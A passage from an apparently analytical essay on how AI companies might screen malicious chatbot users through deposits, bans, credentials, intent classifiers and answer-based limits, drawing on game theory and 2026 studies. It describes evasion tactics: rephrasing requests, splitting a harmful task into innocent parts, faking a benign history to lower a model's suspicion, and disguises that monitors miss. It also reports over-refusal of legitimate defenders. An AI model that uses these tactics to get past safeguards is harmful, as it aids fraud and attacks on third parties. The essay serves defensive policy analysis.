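A malicious user can also behave well until the company trusts her. *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2022) analyses this as a game between a user and a system that classifies inputs and explains its classifications. Honest users want the explanations for their own sake, while malicious users want to collect enough of them to work out private information about the model or attack it in some other way.

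The system keeps an estimate of the probability that the user is honest rather than malicious, and it adds more random noise to its explanations when that estimate is low. It also decides when to block the user. A malicious user starts by sending the sort of queries that honest users send, then switches to queries that serve her attack. If she switches early, she may get caught before she has learned enough, but if she waits too long to switch, the system may block her before she does.

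Kumari and colleagues derive conditions for an equilibrium in which each side follows a cut-off. The system blocks the user once the explanations are informative enough to pass its cut-off. The malicious user imitates honest users until the explanations reach her own cut-off, after which she sometimes attacks. Before that point, the system cannot infer her type from her behaviour.

Kumari and colleagues then simulated the game with four methods of explaining an image classifier's output, using explanations for 500 pictures of flowers to set the statistics. The system blocked the attacker in time with three of the methods, and the attacker won with the fourth. They chose the costs and rewards separately for each method, and assumed the lowest cost of attacking and the highest reward for the one where the attacker won, so the results don't mean that such systems stop three attackers in four.

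The system's task is also easier in the model than it would be for a chatbot, because the model assumes that honest users never send suspicious queries. Honest users do send dual-use requests, so a chatbot may be unable to tell when a malicious user stops imitating them. The malicious user may also lose little by waiting, since she gets useful answers to her harmless questions in the meantime.

### Why malicious users will not choose a punishment

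If the burdens of 1 and 60 work as intended, everyone who takes the bounded answer is malicious. The company would then know who its ten malicious users were and might want to ban or report them to the police. The revelation principle shows why the company cannot do either under an open scheme.

By that principle, a company could replace any scheme whose rules users understand with a question about their type, and give each user what users of the type she reports chose under the old scheme. A malicious user who told the truth would get what she got before. If she claimed to be honest, she would get what honest users got, which she could already have had by acting as they did. She did not prefer that option, so she has no reason to lie.

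In any open scheme, a malicious user can imitate an honest user or leave, so she does at least as well as the better of those two options. With burdens of 1 and 60, imitation is worth −20 to her and leaving is worth 0, so no open scheme with that full-answer option can reduce her payoff below 0.

Suppose the company announces a penalty of 100 for anyone who takes the bounded answer. That answer is now worth −98 to a malicious user, so she leaves. If she can't get help elsewhere, her leaving reduces harm by 50. That reduction may be worthwhile, but the company catches nobody. Honest users who had settled for the bounded answer, perhaps because they couldn't complete the task, would also have to leave or take the penalty.

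The penalty can also backfire. If the burden on malicious users were 39 instead of 60, the full answer would be worth 1 to them and the bounded answer 2, so without a penalty they would choose the bounded one. With the penalty, the full answer becomes their best option, because 1 is better than leaving with nothing. Each malicious user who switches adds 1,950 of harm. A company that wants malicious users to take the bounded answer has to promise not to penalize them for it, and keep that promise. Similarly, in Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance model, careless drivers are willing to identify themselves by buying full cover because the insurer charges them only the price of their own risk.

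The argument assumes that users know the rules and that the company learns nothing more about users later. A company that can discover misuse afterwards can penalize it, which is the idea behind deposits.

A concealed test works because users do not know the rules. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about investment scams, then offers a list of people who recently lost money to one. A man who asked because he is worried about his mother has no use for the list, but a fraudster might, because past victims are promising targets. If she accepts it without suspecting a test, the company learns something about her plans. Once fraudsters hear about the test, they will decline the list, and the company will learn nothing from their refusal.

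The company can keep inventing new offers, and each will work until people recognise it. It could also announce that some attractive offers are tests without saying which. Fraudsters might then avoid all such offers, which would make the system less useful to them but let them escape detection again. Careless users may still fall for a test that others know about, and experiments can measure how many do.

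### Medieval ordeals

Legal history provides the best-known claim that a choice revealed guilt. For 400 years, European courts decided some difficult criminal cases by ordeal. The defendant plunged an arm into boiling water to pick out a ring, and the court acquitted him if his arm was unharmed. Leeson's working paper *Ordeals* (2010) describes another form, in which a priest dunked the defendant in a pool, and sinking counted as proof of innocence and floating as proof of guilt.

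In a journal article with the same title, Leeson (2012) argues that these trials accurately sorted the guilty from the innocent. People believed that God would condemn the guilty and spare the innocent, so a guilty defendant expected the water to burn him and the court to convict him, while an innocent one expected to come out unharmed. Only the innocent were willing to go through with the ordeal. The priest could therefore infer that a willing defendant was innocent, and he manipulated the ordeal so that the defendant passed. *Trial by Ordeal* (2010), a post about Leeson's work on the blog The Big Questions, gives the example of a priest who swaps the boiling water for tepid, and adds that guilty defendants would confess to avoid the ordeal.

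Everyone faced the same cauldron, but the ordeal seemed a far heavier burden to the guilty because of what defendants believed about it. This is an ingenious explanation of a practice that otherwise looks senseless, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

The separation would have worked only if nearly everyone firmly held a false belief. A guilty man who doubted it could volunteer, and the priest would take him for innocent and let him pass. The priests' leniency would also have spread doubt, because people would notice if everyone who volunteered got off. To maintain the belief, priests would sometimes have had to convict a volunteer, who on Leeson's account was innocent. Some innocent defendants may also have lacked the faith to put an arm into what looked like boiling water.

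The accuracy of ordeals is also hard to check, because courts used them when they had no better evidence, and there is usually no other way to know who was guilty. A high acquittal rate would fit Leeson's theory, but it would also fit the possibility that priests disliked maiming people and let most defendants pass, guilty or not.

Even if Leeson is right, a malicious chatbot user can close the window, while the court would not let his defendants go home. A guilty defendant's choice to confess and be punished was consistent with the revelation principle because he expected the ordeal to end in a conviction and a scalded arm.

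## Deposits, penalties and credentials in theory

A deposit is money or standing that a user forfeits if the company finds misuse. Everyone puts down the same amount, but people who misuse the answer lose it more often, so the deposit can fall more heavily on malicious users. This doesn't depend on a false belief, unlike the ordeal, which seemed a heavier burden to the guilty only because of what people believed. The company only has to find out some of the time what people did after it answered, even though it didn't know their intent when it did so.

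### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the company gives the bounded answer for free and asks for a deposit before it gives the full one. After a later investigation, it keeps the deposits of half of the malicious users and, by mistake, 1% of the honest ones. A deposit of 100 then costs a malicious user 50 on average and an honest user 1. The full answer is worth 38 more than the bounded one to a malicious user and 3 more to an honest user, so only honest users put down the deposit, whereas a fee of 100 would deter both groups.

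Let D be the deposit, m the chance that a malicious user forfeits it and h the chance that an honest user does. The two groups separate if

h × D ≤ 3

m × D ≥ 38

With h at 0.01, the deposit can be at most 300. With m at 0.5, it has to be at least 76, so any deposit from 76 to 300 works. If the company catches only a tenth of malicious users, the minimum rises to 380, above the maximum of 300, so no deposit works.

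In general, D has to lie between 38/m and 3/h. Such a D exists only if

m / h ≥ 38/3, or about 12.7

Malicious users therefore have to lose their deposits at least 12.7 times as often as honest users do. The ratio is 50 when the company catches half of the malicious users, but falls to 10, below the required level, when it catches a tenth. A larger deposit can't make up for a low ratio, because it raises both groups' expected losses in the same proportion.

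The table uses the original chances of 0.5 and 0.01. The totals are calculated as before, and forfeited deposits count as a loss to honest users.

| Deposit | Average loss to an honest user | Average loss to a malicious user | Who takes the full answer | Total for 1,000 requesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 25 | Everyone | −10,595 |
| 76 | 0.76 | 38 | Honest users | 8,648 |
| 150 | 1.50 | 75 | Honest users | 7,915 |
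| 300 | 3.00 | 150 | Honest users | 6,430 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 200 | Nobody | 6,430 |

The smallest deposit that works gives the best total, but it leaves no room for error. If the company caught 45% of malicious users instead of half, a deposit of 76 would cost them only 34 on average, and all ten would take the full answer. A deposit of 150 works as long as the company catches slightly more than a quarter of them. Honest users lose more with a larger deposit, but that money isn't necessarily wasted, because someone receives it. If the company gives forfeited deposits to fraud victims, the total is 9,400 at any deposit from 76 to 300.

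A deposit that covers several answers works less well. Suppose one deposit covers ten answers, each with the same chances of detection, and the company investigates only after it has given all ten. A malicious user gains 380 and is almost certain to lose the deposit, so the deposit has to be slightly more than 380 to deter misuse. But an honest user's chance of losing it has risen to nearly 10%, so she will put down at most about 314.

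### Bonds for email from strangers

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed a scheme of this kind for spam in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. Strangers who want to email someone would first post a bond, in an amount the recipient sets. After reading the message, she either keeps the money or returns it. She has to ask every stranger for the same bond because she doesn't yet know who is writing, but she can treat them differently once she has read their messages. A spammer can expect to lose his bond more often than a long-lost friend, so the same bond costs him more on average.

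The sender knows whether he is writing to an old friend or advertising pills to a stranger, and the proposed bond gives him a reason to act on that knowledge. A filter has to classify a message by its words, and internet providers reported that spammers had adapted to new filters in as little as two hours.

Loder and colleagues model good and bad senders, whose messages differ in their average value to the recipient. They prove that bad senders face a higher expected cost than good senders if the gap in that average value is larger than the gap between the most a good sender and the most a bad sender can gain from a message. The condition can fail when good senders have a great deal to gain from being read, because a self-interested recipient then does best to take their bonds too.

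Email is an easier case than AI in one respect. The recipient learns whether a message was welcome by reading it, while an AI company that supplies a scam script does not hear the phone call in which someone uses it.

### Where deposits fail

The worked example assumes that a malicious user risks her own money. If she can buy a stolen payment card for a tenth of the amount she can charge to it, a deposit of 300 costs her 30, which is less than the 38 she gains. Honest users won't put down more than 300, so no deposit they would accept would deter her. She might also take over an honest user's account and risk the owner's deposit. If hijackings and mistaken findings together cost 4% of honest users their deposits, the ratio of detection rates falls to 12.5 and no deposit works.

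Some honest users can't spare the money, even if they would probably get it back. If three in ten of them can't afford 76, they settle for the bounded answer and the total falls from 8,648 to 7,982. The scheme is still better than giving everyone the bounded answer, but it leaves out poorer users, while an established fraud ring could easily pay. A cautious person may also refuse a 1% risk of losing 300, even though the average loss is only 3.

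Untraced harm is probably the most serious difficulty. Suppose victims report 40% of frauds, and the company can trace a quarter of those to an answer it gave. It then catches 10% of malicious users, too few for any deposit to work if it also penalizes 1% of honest ones. If demanding stronger proof before confiscating a deposit cut that 1% to 0.1% without letting more malicious users escape, the ratio of the two rates would rise to 100. Deposits from 380 to 3,000 would then work, but fewer people could afford them. The company would also have to hold the money until the harm came to light, which can take years for an investment scam.

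If the company keeps a deposit of 300 each time it finds misuse, it has a reason to find misuse where there is none. An outside body could decide disputed cases, and the money could go to victims, but the company would then have less reason to pay for investigations. An opponent of attention bonds predicted in a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice that they would cost billions of dollars to build and become a constant source of fraud. A system that moves money on one party's word does invite false claims and theft.

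### Deciding whom to check

Investigations cost money, so a company will want to check as few people as it can. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied this problem for investors and firms. Only the firm knows how much its project earned, unless it pays for an audit, which reveals the figure without error. If the investor accepted less whenever the firm reported poor results and never required an audit, the firm would always report poor results. The firm therefore has to pay a fixed sum when there is no audit, and it is audited only when it claims it should pay less.

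Townsend used the model to explain why ordinary debt has this form, with bankruptcy as the audit. The model also explains why many insurance policies don't cover small losses, since checking a small claim isn't worth the cost. An AI company could likewise give anyone the bounded answer without checking them, and investigate only people who ask for the full answer.

Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule about which reports to check. In the running example, the company could investigate a random half of the users who take the full answer. Both chances of forfeiture would halve, to 0.25 and 0.005, and the deposit would have to be between 152 and 600 to work. This would halve the company's investigation costs but double the deposit users have to put down.

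The comparison fails because an audit in Townsend's model always reveals the truth, while no audit can establish what a user plans to do with an answer. The company can investigate what the user did later, but it may still miss things, however much it spends.

### Bans as forfeited standing

A ban works like a deposit, because the user forfeits the account's future value. But unlike a cash deposit, an account is worth different amounts to different people. A consultant who uses hers every day might lose 500 from a ban. With a 1% chance of a mistaken ban, her expected loss is 5, more than the 3 she gains from the full answer. A fraudster who wants one script and can open a new account tomorrow loses almost nothing, so the threat of a ban may deter only the consultant.

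Loder and colleagues make a similar point about email blacklists, which fail when senders can easily take new identities. They cite earlier work showing that newcomers to an open system have to "pay their dues". A company that gives new accounts full access immediately has nothing to take away from someone who misuses that access and then opens another account.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed combining bans with identity checks in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models. Under the proposal, an AI company would leave dangerous biology out of its main model's training data and offer that knowledge only through a separate service. Users would have to submit identification such as a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price. Several AI monitors would read the queries and answers, and human experts would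 check the most suspicious ones. If they found evidence of planned bioterrorism, the company would ban the user permanently and refer them to the FBI. The passport makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name and easier to prosecute them, so the penalty for misuse is much greater than losing an account.

Redwood argues that the monitors would not have to be very reliable, because it assumes that making a bioweapon would take a lot of advice. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and the company has only a 5% chance of catching each harmful query. The chance that the attacker gets all 100 answers without being caught is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. In the same calculation, one harmless query in a thousand goes to a human reviewer. An honest biologist who sends 100 queries therefore has about a 10% chance that a reviewer reads at least one, but she loses only some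 privacy if the reviewer recognises it as harmless.

The 99.4% figure assumes that each query is an independent chance of detection. An attacker who finds a disguise that the monitors consistently miss can use it 100 times. Redwood acknowledges that its plan would fail in that case, but hopes that attackers would be banned before they found such a disguise. Because attackers can do some of their experimenting on openly released models, Redwood wants testers to try the same thing before launch. More than 200 people might also try, with one escaping detection by luck. To guard against this, Redwood would close the service or tighten the monitoring once the FBI has more than three open investigations.

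Repeated monitoring helps when an attacker gains little until she has the last answer, as Redwood assumes for bioweapons. It helps less when each answer is useful on its own, as a scam script is. Redwood treats cybercrime separately because it thinks a company probably couldn't remove hacking skills from its main model and might not be able to check every user's identity, which would weaken bans. But it suggests that a company could let through as many as 100,000 criminal queries and still keep the damage below $100 million.

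### Evidence that only some people can produce

A company can also ask for evidence before it answers. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied schemes in which the messages a person can send depend on the truth about them. For example, a doctor can show a medical licence, which most other people don't have. Such evidence could remove the minimum gain that malicious users can secure by copying honest users, because they could no longer copy everything an honest user does.

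A company can sometimes screen users better by asking for evidence that describes honest users less accurately. In *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, Strausz (2017) describes an example from Green and Laffont with three types of people, and a company's users could have the same structure. Suppose the company wants to give full answers to students and licensed researchers but not to outsiders. An outsider can borrow a student card but not a licence. A student can show her own card or ask her supervisor to vouch for her with his licence. Accepting student cards would let outsiders in, so the company should accept only licences, which students can still use through their supervisors.

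The revelation principle in its usual form fails in this example, because the scheme works only if students present evidence that belongs to another type. Strausz reports that the principle holds in Green and Laffont's model under a "nested range condition", which requires that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. The example violates this condition because an outsider can pass for a student and a student for a researcher, but an outsider can't pass for a researcher. Strausz restores the principle by having the scheme specify the evidence as well as the outcome. The student truthfully says that she is a student, and the company tells her to bring her supervisor's licence.

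### Matching credentials to answers

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Evžen Wybitul of ETH Zurich proposes using credentials from outside bodies to decide who gets which answers. Experts would first sort a field's knowledge into categories by risk. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is low-risk and open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, are moderate-risk and require an identity check. Information about viral surface proteins is high-risk and requires a biosafety certificate.

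When a user asks a question, the model starts to produce an answer and the system identifies the answer's category. If the user holds the credential for that category, she gets the answer. If not, the system refuses and tells her which credential she needs. When the system is unsure of the category, it might let the model finish but keep a more detailed log and review the answer before releasing it.

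Sorting answers instead of requests helps against users who split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, because each part has to pass its own check. But some knowledge may be essential to both harmless and harmful work, as Wybitul acknowledges, and dividing that knowledge more finely doesn't help. The system also needs a reliable way to recognise categories. Wybitul suggests separate classifiers, or a model that keeps each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module, so that an attacker who stopped a module from activating would also lose its knowledge. Nobody had tested the module design when he proposed it.

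Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Using the topics of a million Claude conversations, he also calculates that a crude system requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of conversations. The burden on biologists could be much higher than this average, because they may face the check every day. The sample covers only the Free and Pro versions of Claude's chat service, so it excludes businesses that connect to the model directly.

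He argues that access controls can be a strict improvement if the company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse. Honest users can then accept the refusal, as before, or verify themselves and get the answer. This can't leave them worse off, but it can harm other people, because a malicious user with the right credential now gets an answer the company used to refuse.

In the running example, a scheme that gives full answers to credential holders and bounded answers to everyone else can still be worth using if one holder is malicious, but only if nearly all honest users get the credential. If only half of them get it, they gain at most 1,485, which is less than the 1,950 of harm that one malicious holder adds.

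### What a credential leaves uncertain

A certificate shows that an institution has trained or approved someone, but like an identity check, it doesn't establish intent. At best, certificate holders misuse answers less often than other people. A disgruntled laboratory worker with a valid certificate would pass the check, and her training may make her more dangerous than an outsider.

People can also steal or share credentials. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions reports that people had used Anthropic's Mythos model without authorisation, although the company had heavily restricted access to it. Requiring credentials can also exclude legitimate researchers. Wybitul notes that they may live in countries that don't issue the right certificate, and suggests that companies approve them by hand in the meantime.

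Credentials may do more good by making penalties effective than by predicting behaviour. Wybitul expects identity checks for moderate-risk answers to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators. In the deposit example, a verified name would raise the chance that the company catches a malicious user and make a ban harder to escape. But identity checks also link a person's name to every sensitive question they have asked, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

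### Credentials that reveal less

Cryptographers have tried to reduce this risk with credentials that prove one fact and hide the rest. For example, a credential can prove that someone is over 18 without revealing their date of birth. These credentials usually need structured data. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega et al., 2026) describes a way to get them from messier records, such as emails or a purchase history. A security tester might use it to show that clients have paid her for security testing for several years, without revealing who they are.

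The process runs inside secure hardware, which is designed to keep even the computer's operator from seeing the data it processes. The program logs in to the user's bank or email provider and fetches the records. A language model then answers a fixed question about them, and the hardware signs the result. Whoever checks the credential sees the result, the question and the type of source, but not the records. Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype that issues credentials from financial, health, email and code data.

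They aim to guarantee soundness and privacy. Soundness means the result came from the stated model, the stated question and records from approved sources. Privacy means nothing about the records gets out except what the result implies. Both depend on the hardware, which researchers have broken in several ways, and neither guarantees that the model's conclusion is correct.

A user can also change the underlying records. In a test with real Amazon purchase data, the credential rated a person's expertise in a type of product. Improving the rating required paying for real purchases, but a modest budget still raised it noticeably. Faking a history is therefore a burden of the kind discussed earlier, and in the running example it would deter a malicious user only if it cost her more than 38. The supplier of the language model could also train it to hide private information in its answers. Breckenridge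 and colleagues found that limiting the form of the answer substantially reduced this leakage, though they warn that more detailed credentials would be more vulnerable.

Privacy can also make penalties harder to enforce, because a company may struggle to ban a user it can't identify. Breckenridge and colleagues say that their credentials can work with existing systems for revoking an anonymous person's credential or limiting how often she uses it. A company could use such a system to keep a banned user out without learning her name, but it could refer her to the police only if someone could identify her.

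### Giving defenders a head start

In computer security, an AI company can sometimes identify the people who need a model's answers for defence, because they own the systems under threat. The company can give these defenders a new model before anyone else. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how long this head start should last and how much of the harm from a breach the defender should have to pay for.

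In his model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A defensive window gives the bank time to search before the attacker can start. The bank searches less if it is liable for only a small share of the harm, because it then has less reason to spend money on prevention.

Gans finds that partial liability can be better than making the bank pay for all of the harm, even with a defensive window, because the attacker responds to the bank. If he expects the bank to repair flaws quickly, he hurries to find one first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full liability leads the bank to spend 10 more on defence. This would reduce expected harm by 15 if the attacker carried on as before, but his extra effort adds 8 back, so the bank spends 10 to prevent 7 of harm.

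A longer window weakens this objection, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker gets access. Gans finds that full liability is best once the window is long enough. But a longer window also delays everyone else's access, and if that access is valuable enough, a shorter window with partial liability can be better. Depending on these tradeoffs, the best choice may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it to everyone at once. When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged release is the best choice in more cases, though the best window is not necessarily longer.

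These results hold when the bank starts with a sufficiently small exposure to attack, which may not be true of organisations with a lot of old software. The model also has only one bank and one attacker. In practice, many organisations run the same software, and when one of them repairs a flaw, the repair can show attackers where to look in the others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines this problem in Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early access to Mythos for defensive work. The paper looks at, among other things, whether the flaws these firms disclosed also helped attackers.

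## Experiments on reading intent from words and history

Deposits and credentials burden honest users and exclude some of them. A company could instead try to infer what users want from what they have already written. This requires no extra money or effort from honest users, and no institution has to vouch for them. It also lets a security tester get a full answer immediately, whereas she would get a limited one under a rule that ignored purpose.

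Inferring intent from a user's words and history fails against malicious users who imitate honest ones well, but it can catch careless ones. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well models infer intent from text and how they use it.

### One task with three purposes

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set states one task with a benign purpose, with a malicious purpose, and in a dual-use version that could have either, along with four rewordings of the dual-use version. The subject, the kind of help and the level of detail stay the same within a set, so differences between a model's answers should come from the purpose. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four computer science students reviewed the result.

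A well-calibrated model would help fully with the benign version and hold back on the dual-use and malicious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each reply for harm and helpfulness, and an unsafe reply scored zero however helpful it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 20 models averaged 0.42, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. Scores were low partly because malicious prompts leave little room for safe help, but the average on dual-use prompts alone was still only 0.48.

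The models were also inconsistent across different wordings of the same dual-use request. The average model answered every wording safely in 53% of the sets of wordings and every wording unsafely in 21%. In another 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. A malicious user who gets a safe answer to one of those requests can rephrase it and try again.

Better recognition of intent would not fix some of these failures. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response each prompt called for. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a bounded answer or a refusal, although it had supplied unsafe detail when it answered the prompts.

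The dual-use figures are also the least certain. In a check on 120 prompts, the automated harm scores for dual-use replies differed from the average human score by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single human rater differed from the other three by 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 20 models, so it graded its own replies.

### Classifiers that state the intent first

Many companies run a separate classifier, a program that labels a prompt safe or harmful. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether such a classifier improves if it first writes down what the user is trying to achieve. They selected 1,275 prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier to label. Human annotators described the intent behind each prompt in a sentence and labelled the prompt safe or harmful.

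The table gives average F1 scores on five other test sets. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without extra training | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on the written intents and labels | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B rewarded for correct labels | 0.818 |
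| Llama-3.1-8B rewarded for correct labels and accurate intents | 0.836 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best of the existing safety classifiers tested | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 without extra training | 0.815 |

A small model overtook a much larger one after training on fewer than 1,300 prompts, but only a small part of the gain clearly comes from accurate intents. Both rewarded versions had to state an intent before giving a label, and rewarding the accuracy of that statement added only 0.018.

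When the version trained on written intents made a mistake on adversarial prompts, it usually let a harmful one through. These cases made up 69% of its errors on one test set, and the intent it wrote down often repeated the user's cover story. On a set of real chatbot conversations, many of its errors came from judging harmless prompts to be harmful because they contained alarming words. The more advanced training methods corrected many errors of both kinds, but about 30% remained under every method, and many of these involved dual-use requests.

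People also found the prompts hard to judge. Annotators' agreement on whether a prompt was harmful scored 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose the company in the running example uses the best classifier, and that it catches 83.6% of malicious users and wrongly flags 16.4% of honest ones, which would give an F1 of 0.836 on a balanced test set. Among users it doesn't flag, the odds of malice fall from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 505. Full answers are worthwhile only when the odds are below 1 to 650, so the company should still give everyone the bounded answer. If the full answer led to harm of 500 instead of 2,000, the threshold would be 1 to 150, and giving full answers to everyone the classifier passes would raise the total by about 1,700. These figures assume that malicious users do not adapt to the classifier.

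### What models infer about the user

A classifier judges one prompt, but a chatbot may also have the user's earlier requests. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested how much these earlier requests matter. They first trained four copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles about why people use AI. Each copy's articles gave users a different main motive: exploiting others, helping people, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or just finishing a task. The researchers then gave each copy requests from OpenSafeIntent, each preceded by five earlier requests from the same fictional user. The five requests implied either a helpful or an exploitative purpose.

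The three copies with the kinder view of users were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to attribute bad intent to a dual-use request with the exploitative history than with the helpful one. With no history, these copies attributed bad intent to at most 23% of dual-use requests. A helpful history could lower that rate by at most 23 points, so the exploitative history must account for some of the difference.

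This matters because a malicious user would write the helpful history. The experiment is good evidence that a bad record counts against a user, but weaker evidence of how much a fake good record would help her. She could type one in a few minutes, whereas an account with years of ordinary use would be harder to fake.

The fourth copy attributed bad intent to 99% of dual-use requests and 78% of benign ones, and the histories did not change how it classified the dual-use requests. Honest users of such a model could do little to clear themselves. These attributions did not make the model safer. Its assistance score was 0.79 on benign requests, compared with 0.87 for the original model, but 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03. A model's reports about a user's intent are therefore an unreliable guide to how it will treat that user.

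In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the link between belief and treatment more directly. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, some of which carry information about the user. The researchers trained a small add-on to compress that information into 128 numbers. To make sure these captured what the model had inferred, they gave the 128 numbers to a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation and had to answer questions about the user as the first copy would.

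They then shifted Llama-3.1-8B's estimate of intent from adversarial towards benign while it processed a set of harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, and so did changing the model's estimate of the user's gender.

The model therefore seems to act on something like a belief about the user, although the request itself still matters a lot, since most refusals remained. It is less clear exactly what the change altered. The direction for adversarial intent was nearly the same as those for hostility and distrust of AI, so the model may represent threat in general instead of specifically estimating what the user plans to do. That representation may also include how dangerous the request looks. The refusal test used one fairly small model.

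Users of a hosted chatbot can change its internal activations only through the text they write. Together, the two experiments suggest that an invented history could make a model less suspicious and so more willing to help. The studies used different models, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Checking the reply as well as the user

Histories also matter when a user spreads one harmful task over several harmless-looking questions. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built TurnGate, a monitor for such conversations. TurnGate checks each reply before the chatbot sends it, along with the conversation so far, and blocks the reply if it would give the user enough information to carry out the harm. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than earlier defences and seldom blocks benign conversations.

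The monitor blocks users based on the combined content of the answers they receive, although it is described as detecting intent. It would block an honest user at the same point if they asked the same questions and got the same replies.

### Limiting the answer whatever the intent

Some researchers would rely almost entirely on the content of the answer. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5, which it trained to produce "safe completions". Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the reason with two requests for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. Both ask for the same information, but one sounds like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more sinister. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

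During safe-completion training, the model's reward is its reply's helpfulness score multiplied by the reply's safety score, each from 0 to 1. A very helpful reply with seriously dangerous detail earns nothing, because its safety score is 0. A general reply that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so the model learns to give as much help as the safety rules allow. Stated intent still matters in one case. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information.

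Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained for safe completion and the other for refusal. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version's more helpful 30% of the time.

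GPT-5 also scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts, though the two models differ in many other ways. Its failures were milder too. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These are good results for a method that doesn't require the company to know who is asking. But honest experts get less help. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 declined to give the currents, battery types or misfire probability. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit model with no numbers. A licensed pyrotechnician would get the same reply as anyone else. In the running example, every honest user would lose 3 units this way.

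The automated scores are a poor measure of this loss, because Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over replies they had classed as safe. If o3 gave an honest expert a complete answer and the grader called it unsafe, o3 got no credit for its usefulness. The human reviewers compared replies without this filter, but they were not the people who needed the answers.

General answers may also be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues judged 58% of high-level replies to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The rate was only 19% when a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. Models may have chosen high-level replies for the riskier requests, so the comparison doesn't prove that vagueness is dangerous. But the pattern is plausible, since even a general account of how fraudsters win people's trust may help a fraudster.

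### Content rules for computer security

The security firm Irregular has developed a content-based approach for requests about hacking. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and clear the activity logs. The versions differed only in their opening lines, but all three models refused one and complied with the other.

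Linder and colleagues recommend that companies disregard the opening lines and rate the technical substance. They weigh how much of an attack the model would carry out, how harmful that attack could be and how much expertise the answer supplies against how much it would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. A model that scans code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. One that writes a program to exploit the flaws contributes much more, and one that finds targets and runs the program carries out almost the whole attack.

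The last of these ratings still gives evidence of intent, since a request that legitimate users rarely make is more likely to be malicious. This is better evidence than a stated purpose, because a malicious user can't make a rare request common by explaining it. But she may be able to split it into common requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating each request separately misses such attacks, so they want companies to also watch for patterns across requests.

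The framework lets each company decide how much risk to accept. One strict policy would allow only requests with low potential for harm and at least a moderate benefit to defenders. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the work, acknowledges that this would probably block many legitimate defenders. They would include a tester whose client has asked for a working exploit, even though she has the client's permission. The ratings come from expert judgement, so they can make a company's policy more consistent, but they don't show that it prevents attacks.

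*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model can't reliably verify whether a user has permission, so the decision to refuse should also depend on the target of the work. It proposes that AI agents always refuse to help with offensive security in government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. This would protect hospitals from some attackers, but it would also deny help to the people hospitals hire to test their defences. A model can't tell these testers from attackers by the content of their requests, but it could with a credential from the hospital.

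### Expressed and concealed intent

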